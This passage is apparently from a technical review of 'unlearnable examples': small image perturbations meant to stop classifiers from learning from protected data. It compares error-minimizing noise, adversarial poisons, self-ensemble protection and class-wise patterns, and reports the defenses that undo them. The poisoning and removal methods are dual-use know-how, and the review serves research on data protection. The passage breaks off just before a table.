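Huang et al. and Fowl et al. seem to contradict each other. Both perturbed all of CIFAR-10 within 8/255, using PGD and a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on clean data. Huang et al. ran PGD for 20 steps and found that sample-wise error-maximizing noise did not stop a network from learning. Fowl et al. ran it for 250 steps and got the strongest result of any method they compared.

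The number of steps is the obvious difference, and their appendix supports this explanation. Clean test accuracy fell from 16.53% with 50 steps to 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250, though they did not test 20. The augmentation explains little, because leaving it out raised accuracy only to 6.96%. Both papers used the same surrogate architecture, so that can't be the cause.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made class-targeted poisons with different numbers of steps, using ordinary PGD and MI-FGSM, a variant that adds up gradients from successive steps to keep the direction steady. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set for 100 epochs and measured how many of the perturbed images fooled four networks trained on clean CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

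| Attack | Surrogate | Images that fooled clean networks, average | Final clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | ResNet-50 | 17.34 | 61.84 |
| PGD, 100 steps | ResNet-50 | 80.26 | 11.59 |
| PGD, 250 steps | ResNet-18 | 91.70 | 8.15 |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 25.27 |
| MI-FGSM, 100 steps | ResNet-18 | 41.46 | 14.58 |
| MI-FGSM, 250 steps | ResNet-18 | 38.12 | 12.36 |

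The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same surrogate. Increasing the step count from 10 to 100 cut accuracy from 61.84% to 11.59%.

Attacks on a trained network usually take ten or twenty steps, as *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* (2024) points out, and these are often enough to change the network's prediction. Further steps keep raising the loss after the label has changed, so the image gains stronger features of the wrong class. The same paper proves that adding a penalty on the size of the perturbation prevents this, because the search then settles either on an image that the surrogate still classifies correctly or on the misclassified image closest to the original. Stopping as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake would probably produce a similarly weak poison.

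The number of steps is not the only factor, however. The 10-step poisons of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did substantial damage, while the 20-step noise of Huang and colleagues did little. The two experiments also used different surrogates and training schedules, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues aimed each class at a fixed wrong class. Any of these differences could have made their poisons stronger. A protector can also get a fairly strong poison from few steps by choosing them better, as the 10-step MI-FGSM result of 25.27% shows.

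Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether longer attacks make better poisons because they fool more networks, and found that this was not the reason. MI-FGSM with 250 steps fooled networks trained on clean data on only 38% of images, yet a network trained on the perturbed images reached only 12.36% accuracy. Another attack, which combined colour changes, small shape distortions and added noise, fooled the clean-trained networks on 91% of images, about as often as 250-step PGD. A network trained on those images still reached 80.00% accuracy, so a high fooling rate does not prove that a dataset is protected.

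The dispute most likely arose because Huang and colleagues stopped their attack too early, with the other differences contributing somewhat. A 20-step untargeted attack with all of Fowl and colleagues' other settings would test this, but that experiment is missing. Either way, the negative result applies to a short attack, not to error-maximizing noise in general.

Longer attacks do not stop the network from reaching much higher accuracy early in training. The ResNet-18 trained on the 250-step poisons reached 57.30% clean test accuracy at the eighth epoch before falling to 8.15%, so a trainer who stopped at the peak would have had a model about seven times as accurate as the final one. With 100-step poisons, the peak was 45.02%, so extra steps can lower the final accuracy without lowering the peak.

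The trainer needs some clean images to find the best point to stop training. Chen and colleagues set aside 2,500 perturbed images for validation, as a trainer without clean data would have to do. For most types of perturbation, accuracy on these images stayed close to training accuracy, so it did not show when to stop. A trainer could avoid this problem by photographing and labeling a few hundred objects to use as clean validation data.

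### Using training checkpoints as surrogates

Adversarial poisons depend on a single finished network, but the trainer's network changes throughout training. Chen and colleagues developed self-ensemble protection (SEP) to make poisons that mislead a network throughout that process. They train one surrogate on clean data and save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. They then look for perturbations that push an image toward the wrong class at all the checkpoints together.

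Attackers often combine several networks to make adversarial examples that work on unfamiliar ones, but training many networks on a large dataset takes a lot of computation. A single training run provides multiple checkpoints without extra training. Chen and colleagues compared the gradients that different checkpoints gave for the same 1,000 images and found them close to perpendicular, as were the gradients from networks with five different architectures. Each checkpoint therefore contributes a largely different direction for changing the image.

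In its simplest form, SEP replaces the surrogate's gradient in class-targeted PGD with a sum over n checkpoints:

G(x) = Σₖ ∇x L(fₖ(x), g(y))

Here fₖ is the k-th checkpoint. The full method makes two changes to this:

- It compares features instead of labels. Each checkpoint turns an image into a list of numbers in its last layer before the classification. SEP moves the perturbed image's list toward the average list for clean images of the target class. A perturbed airplane then resembles a typical dog in the network's internal description, instead of merely receiving the label "dog".
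- It takes 15 trial steps before each real one. Every trial step uses one randomly chosen checkpoint, with a correction for how far that checkpoint's gradient was from the average. The real step follows the accumulated direction, which makes it less likely to suit only some of the checkpoints.

The default version trains a ResNet-18 for 120 epochs, saves a checkpoint every eight epochs and takes 30 real steps per image. Each real step requires 15 gradients for the average and 15 for the trial steps, for a total of 900 gradients per image.

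At 8/255, SEP lowered the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 4.73%, compared with 6.25% for the original adversarial poisons. This budget leaves little room for improvement, so the more informative tests used 2/255, where each colour value may change by only two steps. Chen and colleagues cut the original method's runs per image from eight to four so that perturbing the images took about the same amount of computation for both methods.

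| Method at 2/255 | Surrogate training, epochs | Gradients per image | Clean test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finished network | 40 | 1,000 | 41.35 |
| 30 separately trained networks | 3,600 | 900 | 16.32 |
| 30 checkpoints | 120 | 900 | 19.92 |
| 30 checkpoints, comparing features | 120 | 900 | 16.91 |
| 15 checkpoints, comparing features, with trial steps | 120 | 900 | 14.68 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing one network with 30 checkpoints, which halved the accuracy even though each image received only 30 updates instead of 1,000. Once an attack is reasonably long, adding checkpoints helps the protector more than using the same computation for more steps. The benefit levels off at about 30 checkpoints, and using all 120 did not reliably improve the result.

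Chen and colleagues argue that SEP works because networks never classify its images correctly during normal training. Their poisons, made with a ResNet-18, fooled DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 through most of those networks' training on clean data. But the colour-and-distortion attack that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested also fooled most networks and protected the data very little, so misclassification can't be the whole explanation. However, that attack's fooling rate was measured on fully trained networks and might have been lower earlier in training.

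Another experiment by Chen and colleagues fits the idea of misplaced features better. They trained a network on clean images of five CIFAR-10 classes and on poisoned images of the other five, perturbed to contain features of the clean classes. The network recognized clean images of the first five classes but also assigned every clean image of the other five to one of those classes. In a more extreme version, they kept only one class clean and added its features to images of the other nine. The network then assigned every test image to the clean class, because it had learned to recognize the other nine only when the perturbation was present.

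SEP also reduced test accuracy more than the original poisons in tests by Liu, Chen and Zhang. With random flips and crops, a ResNet-18 reached 8.94% test accuracy when trained on SEP images and 19.11% when trained on class-targeted adversarial poisons. Without augmentation, the figures were 28.43% and 35.90%. SEP took about seven and a half hours to perturb CIFAR-10, which was faster than the original method but still slow for 50,000 small images.

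The small budget of 2/255 does not work against every architecture. On CIFAR-100, SEP held a ResNet-18 to 21.16% accuracy at this budget, but a VGG-16 still reached 66.73%. At 8/255, the VGG-16 reached only 3.15%. A protector who wants nearly invisible perturbations therefore needs to test them on architectures other than the surrogate's. Even at 8/255, adversarial training on SEP's CIFAR-10 images restored accuracy to about 82%.

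## Comparing the two kinds of noise and cheaper ways to make them

Error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisons both make CIFAR-10 nearly useless for ordinary training, so someone protecting data has little reason to prefer one based on clean test accuracy alone. They differ more in what the trainer's network learns from them and in how long they take to make.

### What each kind teaches a network

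In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu and colleagues tested how much a trained network relies on the noise instead of the image. They trained a ResNet-18 on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, then gave each image a perturbation made for another, randomly chosen image. For an airplane with noise made for a frog, "frog" counted as the correct prediction. A network that used only the image would score about 10%, because the image and the noise come from the same class about one time in ten.

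After training on error-minimizing noise, the network predicted the noise's label for 44.41% of training images and 44.26% of test images. After training on class-targeted adversarial poisons, it did so for only 17.19% and 17.21%. Error-minimizing noise therefore strongly influences predictions whichever image it is added to, though it determines fewer than half of them. Adversarial noise loses most of its influence when it is added to an image other than the one it was made for.

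Adversarial perturbations do share a pattern within each class. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, subtracted the clean images from the perturbed ones and trained a linear classifier on the differences. It fitted 100% of the labels for both kinds of noise, compared with 53.88% for the clean images. But a network trained on adversarial perturbations may rely on other features, since it also learns features of real objects under the wrong labels. If noise made for an airplane is added to a picture of a ship, the network's prediction depends on both the noise and the ship's own features, which the network also associates with some label. A network trained on error-minimizing noise has learned little about ships, so the ship's features affect its prediction less.

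Whether the noise raises or lowers the loss can't be the only factor. Robust error-minimizing noise, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, also lowers the loss on the correct label, yet it scored only 17.71% and 17.97% in the swap test.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured how much a network learns about real objects from each kind of noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on perturbed images, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. When the frozen layers were untrained, accuracy was 35.97%. The best checkpoint from training on error-minimizing noise reached 39.56%, so the network had learned almost nothing useful. With adversarial poisons, accuracy was 69.99%, and the features kept improving during training even as ordinary test accuracy fell below chance.

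This does not make the poisons very useful to a trainer. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, and got 68.78% accuracy, so a trainer with that many clean images could discard the poisons and lose little. The result matters more to a protector who wants the network to learn nothing about the images, for privacy, for instance.

Adversarial poisons also differed from most other unlearnable data in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025), which examines how training changes each layer of a network. For each layer, Ye, Su and Qian searched for the small parameter change that altered the training loss most. This change affected the loss less in networks trained on most kinds of unlearnable data than in networks trained on clean data, but adversarial poisons were an exception. Ye and colleagues suggest that these poisons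 are a conventional attack and do not make data truly unlearnable. The measurement is hard to interpret, however, because the loss can also become insensitive to small changes when a network fits its training data very confidently.

### Noise as a shortcut

The usual explanation is that the noise acts as a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the training labels and is easier to learn than the objects. Yu and colleagues proposed that the noise works because a linear model can separate the classes by their perturbations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a counterexample in autoregressive noise, where a fixed rule computes each value from neighbouring ones. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of its labels, yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached 17.57% clean test accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In the swap test, the network's predictions matched the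 noise 99.52% of the time. Autoregressive noise is therefore still a shortcut, but one suited to a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels. The pattern has to be easy for the trainer's network to learn, even if it is hard for a linear model.

### What the noise costs to make

Liu and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on each result with random flips and crops.

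| Noise | Time to make, seconds | Clean test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.5 | 23.92 |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | 41 | 12.87 |
| Error-minimizing | 1,650 | 24.82 |
| Autoregressive | 15,230 | 17.57 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 26,780 | 8.94 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 40,140 | 19.11 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 54,460 | 23.24 |

If the time to make the noise is proportional to the number of images, a million images of this size would take about 9 hours with error-minimizing noise, 9 days with class-targeted poisons and 14 minutes with perturbation-induced linearization. Full-size photographs would take longer.

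Synthetic noise needs no surrogate. The protector draws small random patterns from a separate distribution for each class and enlarges them to the size of the image. This method and autoregressive noise limit the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 1, on a colour scale from 0 to 1. That corresponds to a typical change of 4.6/255 per value, but single values may exceed 8/255, so this budget is not quite comparable to a limit of 8/255 on every value.

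Some fast methods work only because they change the images more. One, which takes 9 seconds, applies the same filter to every image in a class. Its original form changes CIFAR-10 pixel values by about 22/255 on average, and networks trained on the filtered images reach only 24.74% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues limited the changes to 8/255, accuracy rose to 87.45%, so the method no longer protected the data.

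### Perturbation-induced linearization

Liu and colleagues save time by using a linear classifier as the surrogate. It has 3,072 weights for each of the ten classes and no constant term, so one gradient takes very little computation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the linear classifier on the clean images for 30 iterations.
2. Give every image a random perturbation δ within the budget.
3. Hold the classifier fixed and take 30 PGD steps on each δ to lower the combined loss below.
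4. Subtract δ from the image and release the result with its original label.

The combined loss is

λ · L(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ) · KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

The left-hand term is the cross-entropy loss on the perturbation δ alone, which is low when the classifier can predict the correct label without the image. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the classifier gives the released image a 10% probability for each class. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on the label pattern, and found that values from 0.3 to 0.9 generally work.

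Subtracting δ makes the two terms compatible. For a linear classifier with no constant term, the scores of x − δ are the scores of x minus those of δ. If δ has a high airplane score, subtracting it from a picture of an airplane lowers the picture's airplane score. The released images then contain less of what the classifier used to recognize the object, and they also contain a new pattern, −δ, that predicts the label.

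The two-class linear classifier from the earlier examples shows how close this comes to an adversarial poison. With only the label term, the best δ is the error-minimizing perturbation, and subtracting it has the same effect as adding the adversarial one, which lowered a score of 3 to −1.8. The divergence term pulls the score toward 0, where both classes are equally likely. With λ = 0.9, the combined loss for the same image is lowest at a score of about −0.9, so the surrogate gives the wrong class a somewhat higher probability for the released image.

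Yet the trained network responds very differently to this noise than to ordinary adversarial poisons. In the swap test, its predictions followed the noise on 96.60% of training images and 96.36% of test images. A linear surrogate probably gives similar perturbations to all images of a class, because its weights push every image in similar directions. A deep surrogate's gradient depends more on the individual image.

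A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 12.77% clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 92.11%, 72.70% and 66.00% when trained on clean images. The paper gives the step size as 8/255 in one place and a tenth of that in another, so anyone reproducing these results should check the official code.

### Does the noise make networks more linear?

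As a general explanation, Liu and colleagues also propose that unlearnable data make a deep network behave more like a linear model, which is too simple to recognize objects well. Their evidence comes from the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so one step along it has exactly the predicted effect. If the function curves, the gradient changes along the way, and the initial direction may no longer be the most damaging. They therefore use the accuracy a network loses to this attack to measure its linearity.

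They perturbed half of CIFAR-10 with their noise and trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture. A one-step attack of 1/255 cut its test accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33%. The same attack cut the accuracy of a network trained on a clean subset of matching size from 87.69% to 59.69%, so the network trained on the mixture lost 16.4 points more. All seven other methods they tested also made the drop in accuracy larger, by 13.37 points for error-minimizing noise and 25.44 for class-targeted poisons.

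A network can become more vulnerable without becoming more linear. If its output changes more steeply with the input, the same small perturbation does more damage. Training on unlearnable data encourages this steeper response, because the network has to detect patterns no larger than 8/255. Liu and colleagues themselves found that their noise generally made the network's output more sensitive to its input. Vulnerability would also rise if more test images lay close to a boundary between classes. Adversarial poisons also train the network to rely on features that small perturbations can alter.

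The size of the effect is not closely tied to linearity either. Autoregressive noise, which a linear model cannot fit, increased the loss more (25.15 points) than perturbation-induced linearization, which aims to make networks linear. The network trained on the mixture still classified almost 90% of clean images correctly, so greater vulnerability alone does not stop a network from recognizing objects.

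A more direct test would compare the actual change in the network's output along a step with the change its gradient predicts. Repeating the attack with more steps would also help, because extra steps gain little against a nearly linear function. Without such tests, the claim about linearity remains a hypothesis. The method's success shows that a linear surrogate is enough to make strong noise, however that noise affects the network.

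### The mutual-information account

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, base their explanation on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Here A and B are the features that a network computes from clean and perturbed images, respectively. H(A) is the uncertainty about A, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. If the mutual information of A and B is low, we can infer little about A from B, so what the network learns from one set of images is of little use on the other. Zhu and colleagues found that effective unlearnable examples always reduced mutual information. In deeper networks, mutual information was even lower and the protection was stronger.

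They then relate mutual information to the covariance of the perturbed features within a class, which describes how widely those features spread around their average. They prove that minimizing this spread reduces mutual information. In the extreme case, all perturbed airplanes have identical features, which identify the class but retain nothing about the individual picture. For ten equally common classes, the mutual information can then be at most ln 10, or about 2.3, the information in the label.

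Their method, Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples (MI-UE), reduces the spread by maximizing the cosine similarity between the features of images in the same class. In their experiments, it protected data significantly better than the best earlier methods, including when the trainer used countermeasures.

The success of MI-UE is better evidence for this account than the association with low mutual information, because low mutual information could be a symptom of failed training. Liu and colleagues' measurements also fit this account. The average cosine similarity between the loss gradients of clean images from the same class was between 0.1 and 0.2 after clean training and mostly between 0.3 and 0.7 after training on unlearnable data.

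A good classifier also gives images of the same class similar features, so a small spread within a class does not by itself make data unlearnable. The damage occurs when those features come from the noise, which clean images lack. The mutual-information account therefore has to be combined with something like the shortcut view to explain why networks learn from the noise rather than the objects.

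### Which noise to choose

Perturbation-induced linearization is a sensible first choice because it takes under a minute and came second to self-ensemble protection in the timed comparison. Class-targeted poisons made with a single fully trained network are harder to justify, since self-ensemble protection was faster and reduced accuracy more. Error-minimizing noise is still a good option if the goal is for the network to learn as little as possible about the objects. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

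| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | Leaves few reusable features; takes 27 minutes | Training on grayscale images restores 89% accuracy |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | Keeps accuracy at 19% even on grayscale images; can perturb images one at a time | Takes 11 hours; teaches features of real objects |
| Self-ensemble protection | Lowest accuracy in the comparison, 9% | Takes 7 hours; JPEG compression at quality 50 restores 83% accuracy |
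| Perturbation-induced linearization | Takes 41 seconds; keeps accuracy at 13%, or 17% on grayscale images | JPEG compression at quality 50 restores 51% accuracy |

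## One perturbation per example or one per class

Whichever kind of noise the protector chooses, they also have to decide whether every image gets its own perturbation or all images of a class share one. Huang and colleagues define the two forms as follows, where n is the number of training images, K is the number of classes and yᵢ is the label of image i:

sample-wise: x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ, with n perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ

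class-wise: x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δ(yᵢ), with K perturbations δ(1), …, δ(K)

Every perturbation has the same budget, whether it is sample-wise or class-wise. On CIFAR-10, the protector stores 50,000 perturbations (0.6 gigabytes) for sample-wise noise but only 10 (about 120 kilobytes) for class-wise noise.

### How class-wise noise builds up

The loop for error-minimizing noise changes mainly in its PGD stage. Instead of taking 20 steps on its own perturbation, each image contributes a single step to the pattern of its class:

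1. Take an image x of class k and add the current pattern δ(k).
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss on the correct label, and move every colour value by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Clip the total change to the budget and store it as the new δ(k).
4. Go on to the next image. If it also belongs to class k, start from the updated pattern.

If most images of a class push a colour value in the pattern upward, that value soon reaches the limit of +8 and stays near it. If they push in different directions, the changes largely cancel. The pattern therefore keeps the changes that lower the loss for the class as a whole. Huang and colleagues take only one step per image so that the pattern does not fit any single image too closely.

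The class-wise patterns were made from a fifth of the training images, about 1,000 per class on CIFAR-10, and then added to the whole training set. The loop that generated them also stopped at an error of 10% instead of 1%. Making class-wise noise took about 10% of the time of a normal training run, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* gives times of 15 minutes for class-wise noise and 90 minutes for sample-wise noise.

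### Three kinds of noise in both forms

Huang and colleagues compared error-minimizing noise with random noise and with error-maximizing noise from a 20-step attack. They perturbed all of CIFAR-10 within 8/255 and trained a ResNet-18.

| Noise | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Network still learns | Learning fails, mainly after epoch 15 |
| Error-maximizing, 20 steps | Network still learns | Learning fails, mainly after epoch 15; peak accuracy 50% |
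| Error-minimizing | Accuracy below 23% | Accuracy below 23% |

Random noise has no effect when each image gets its own, but it prevents the network from learning when all images of a class share the same noise. Since this noise isn't optimized, the sharing alone must cause the damage. A trainer can avoid the damage by stopping at about epoch 15, before the network comes to rely on the pattern. Error-maximizing noise made separately for each image probably failed only because the attack used to generate it was short.

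Huang and colleagues found that error-minimizing noise worked throughout training, but that result depends on the learning rate. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* tested four learning rates and recorded the highest clean test accuracy at any epoch. A ResNet-18 reached 79.30% with class-wise random noise, 49.03% with class-wise error-minimizing noise and 40.80% with sample-wise error-minimizing noise.

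### What a shared pattern gains

On ResNet-18, class-wise error-minimizing noise lowered accuracy to 16.42% on CIFAR-10 and 3.95% on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.93% and 14.81% for sample-wise noise. Across four networks and three datasets, class-wise noise gave lower accuracy in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were two networks on SVHN, where both forms left accuracy near chance. Class-wise noise also gave lower accuracy in every comparison on the ImageNet subset, though the sample-wise tests there used fewer training images.

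Later tests differ on the size of the advantage of class-wise noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, measured CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 14.49% with class-wise noise and 24.56% with sample-wise noise. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reported about 10% for both, which is chance level, so its results could not show a difference.

Class-wise noise also remains more effective when the trainer alters the images during training. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised accuracy to 58.51% with sample-wise noise but only to 17.63% with class-wise noise. With an automatically chosen set of image distortions, accuracy was 42.70% and 22.89%, respectively.

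A pattern shared by all images of a class is easier to learn because its contributions to the gradient add up over those images, as in the linear example of error-minimizing noise. With sample-wise noise, only what the perturbations of a class have in common adds up this way.

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* measured how much sample-wise perturbations from the same class have in common. For error-minimizing noise, two perturbations from the same class had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.002 for different classes. If each perturbation consists of a common part and an unrelated remainder, a similarity of 0.12 means the common part has about 35% of the total length. For error-maximizing noise, the same-class similarity was 0.025, or about 16% of the length. Class-wise perturbations have a similarity of 1 within a class by definition. *Transferable Unlearnable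 Examples* (2022) also makes the common part visible by increasing the contrast of sample-wise error-minimizing noise, which shows a distinct pattern for each class.

A pattern shared by every image in a class is a strong signal for a linear classifier. Suppose every value of each class pattern is +ε or −ε at random, and the classifier uses the ten patterns as its weights. The pattern in an image then adds dε² to the score of the correct class, where d is the number of colour values. On CIFAR-10 this is 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.0. The pattern typically changes each other score by only about 0.05, because the signs of two random patterns agree about as often as they differ. The original image also affects the scores, but rarely enough to change which class scores highest. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reports that this classifier labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed CIFAR-10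 images correctly.

The same paper proves that such a dataset is linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can label every image correctly, with probability at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)),

where N is the number of images and C the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this bound is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, the images would need about 250,000 colour values each, or roughly 290 × 290 pixels. The direct test is the better evidence for small images.

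### Class patterns without a surrogate

If a pattern shared across a class is enough to mislead a network, the protector may not need a surrogate model. *Segue* (2023) points out that random class-wise noise contains no information about the data or the model, so the protector can add it to any dataset.

But noise that is random at every pixel is unreliable. On CIFAR-100, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported 1.30% accuracy for a ResNet-18, while *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* reported 53.59%. Larger blocks work better. One version divides the image into four squares and shifts each square's red, green and blue values up or down by 8. In the test with four learning rates, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with these squares reached at most 32.06% accuracy, lower than with either form of error-minimizing noise.

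*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* uses synthetic noise that combines features of per-example and per-class perturbations. Each image gets a random point near the centre of its class, enlarged into 8 × 8 blocks, so the perturbations differ within a class but share a strong pattern. In the original test, a network trained on the perturbed images reached 13.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about ten points lower than Liu and colleagues' result.

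The smallest pattern is a single pixel. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives all images of a class the same colour at the same position. For each class, the method tries all 1,024 positions with eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 255, and chooses the combination that changes the images most relative to how much the change varies between images. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 15.56% test accuracy. The pixel is not held to the usual limit on perturbation size, since its values can change by up to 255 steps, and a person who enlarges the image may notice it.

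### How a trainer finds the pattern

A trainer can most easily find a class-wise perturbation δ(k) by obtaining the clean original of one image in the class and subtracting it from the released version. The trainer can then subtract δ(k) from every other image in the class. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* recommends different perturbations for different images for this reason.

A trainer without any of the original images can average the perturbed images of a class. On CIFAR-10, a colour value typically varies by about 60 steps from image to image. Averaging 5,000 images shrinks this variation to 60/√5,000, or less than one step, while the shared perturbation keeps its full size of up to 8 steps. The average therefore shows the perturbation on top of a blurred typical image of the class.

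Subtracting this average from the images did not help when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried it. Accuracy stayed at 13.05% with the synthetic noise and 12.62% with the one-pixel changes. The subtraction removes the pattern, but it also subtracts the class's blurred typical image, and the negative of that image becomes a new pattern shared by all training images of the class. The trainer also can't correct test images this way, because choosing which average to subtract requires the image's label.

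Fitting a linear classifier to the perturbed images isolates the pattern more cleanly. The classifier's weights for each class come to resemble that class's perturbation, because the perturbation predicts the label better than any other feature a linear model can use.

### Orthogonal projection

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues turn this into a method for removing the noise without knowing any clean image:

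1. Train a linear classifier on the perturbed images for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one for each class.
2. Factor W into QR, where the columns of Q are ten perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as the columns of W.
3. Replace every image x with x − QQᵀx, which removes the part of the image that lies along those ten directions.
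4. Train an ordinary network on the result.

If the columns of W match the class patterns, the projection removes all ten patterns from every image. It treats all classes alike, so unlike subtracting averages, it doesn't add a new class-dependent pattern. It takes little more computation than ordinary training. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Ordinary training | After projection |
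|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37 | 90.16 |
| Class-wise error-minimizing | 14.49 | 89.98 |
| Class-wise random | 10.03 | 90.37 |
| Four squares per class | 10.32 | 86.87 |
| One pixel per class | 15.35 | 87.94 |
| Synthetic | 25.75 | 87.99 |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing | 24.56 | 65.17 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 7.96 | 14.74 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 13.03 |

Projection lowers accuracy by about four points on clean images, so the 89.98% for class-wise error-minimizing noise is almost a full recovery. The sample-wise results fit the similarity measurements. Error-minimizing perturbations have a moderate common part, and removing it restores much of the accuracy, while projection barely helps with adversarial perturbations, whose common part is weaker.

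Adversarial training left accuracy at 11.77% on data with one-pixel changes because it protects only against small changes. Projection still works against them. A combination of one-pixel changes and error-minimizing noise was harder to undo, with accuracy reaching 39.43% after projection and 12.22% with adversarial training.

Projection is less useful to the trainer when there are many classes and the images are small. On CIFAR-100 it removes 100 directions instead of ten, and accuracy on clean data falls from 74.14% to 26.78%. On data with class-wise error-minimizing noise, it raises accuracy from 1.72% to 41.83%. This is higher than the 26.78% on clean data, probably because the linear classifier learned the noise, so projection removed less of the images. Adversarial training did better on the same noisy data, at 60.31%.

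### Noise that a linear model cannot find

Autoregressive noise protects data even though its perturbations are not linearly separable. The way it is made explains why.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, fill the image from random starting values. A 3 × 3 window slides across it, and the last value in the window is a weighted sum of the other eight:

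xₜ = β₁xₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₂ + … + β₈xₜ₋₈

Each class has its own weights β for each colour channel. The starting values differ for every image, so the perturbations differ too, but all perturbations in a class follow the same rule. The starting values are as likely to be positive as negative, so a perturbation and its exact opposite are equally likely. Over many images they cancel, so neither averaging the perturbations nor training a linear classifier on them reveals the class.

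A convolutional network can detect the rule itself. A filter with a class's weights β₁ to β₈ and a final weight of −1 outputs zero everywhere on that class's noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network from such filters by hand, and it classified the perturbations perfectly.

Linear separability isn't always sufficient either, because the pattern also has to remain easy to recognize after the trainer's usual changes to the images. When *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* generated its synthetic noise separately for each pixel instead of in 8 × 8 blocks, networks trained with random crops and flips still reached high accuracy.

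### Choosing a form

Class-wise noise suits data that arrive over time, because the protector can make the patterns once and add the one for its class to each new image. Tests by Huang and colleagues support this, since four fifths of the protected images were not used to make the noise. The patterns can also come from another dataset. Autoregressive noise is as convenient but doesn't give every image in a class the same pattern, and the same rules worked on three different ten-class datasets. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, JPEG compression at quality 50 restored accuracy to 86.53%, so autoregressive noise is a poor choice if the trainer is likely to recompress the images.

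Class-wise error-minimizing noise had its largest advantage with many classes, where projection also did more damage to the pictures. Averaging is also less effective when each class has few images. Averaging 20 photographs of one person would leave about 13 steps of variation, which is more than the noise, although a single leaked original would still expose the pattern.

Both forms of error-minimizing noise need labels, as does choosing an autoregressive rule. If the protector doesn't know the labels, *Segue*'s generator can use pseudo-labels, which are groups assigned by an algorithm. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* shows that noise made without any labels lacks class patterns and varies more from image to image, so it doesn't have the advantages of a shared pattern.

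Sample-wise noise can still be detected. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proposes training a very simple model and treating a dataset as perturbed if the model fits more than 70% of the labels. A linear classifier fitted 46.53% of the labels in clean CIFAR-10, 100% with class-wise error-minimizing noise, and 99.99% with the sample-wise form. The linear classifier missed autoregressive noise, fitting only 46.96% of the labels, but a two-layer network fitted 96.75%, compared with 57.33% for clean images. The threshold could wrongly flag clean datasets that are easy to fit, such as handwritten digits.

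The choice therefore depends mostly on what the trainer does after detecting the noise. If the trainer takes no countermeasures, class-wise noise takes less computation and is at least as strong. If the trainer may investigate, the protector should give each image its own perturbation and test it against projection, where adversarial poisons did much better than sample-wise error-minimizing noise. A protector who still prefers class-wise noise can make several sets of patterns and choose one at random for each image, so that one leaked original exposes only part of each class. Huang and colleagues measured 25.41% accuracy with two sets, compared with 16.42% with one.

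## When only part of the data is perturbed

In most experiments on unlearnable data, the protector perturbs every training image. A real trainer usually collects images from many sources, and some of those images will be clean. For example, only some users of a website may perturb their photographs, or the trainer may have copied the site before protection began. Even a small share of clean images restores most of the trainer's accuracy, unless every example of a class is perturbed.

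### How quickly accuracy recovers

Huang and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. They trained one ResNet-18 on all the images, perturbed and unperturbed, and another on only the unperturbed images as a clean-only baseline. The table shows clean test accuracy in percent.

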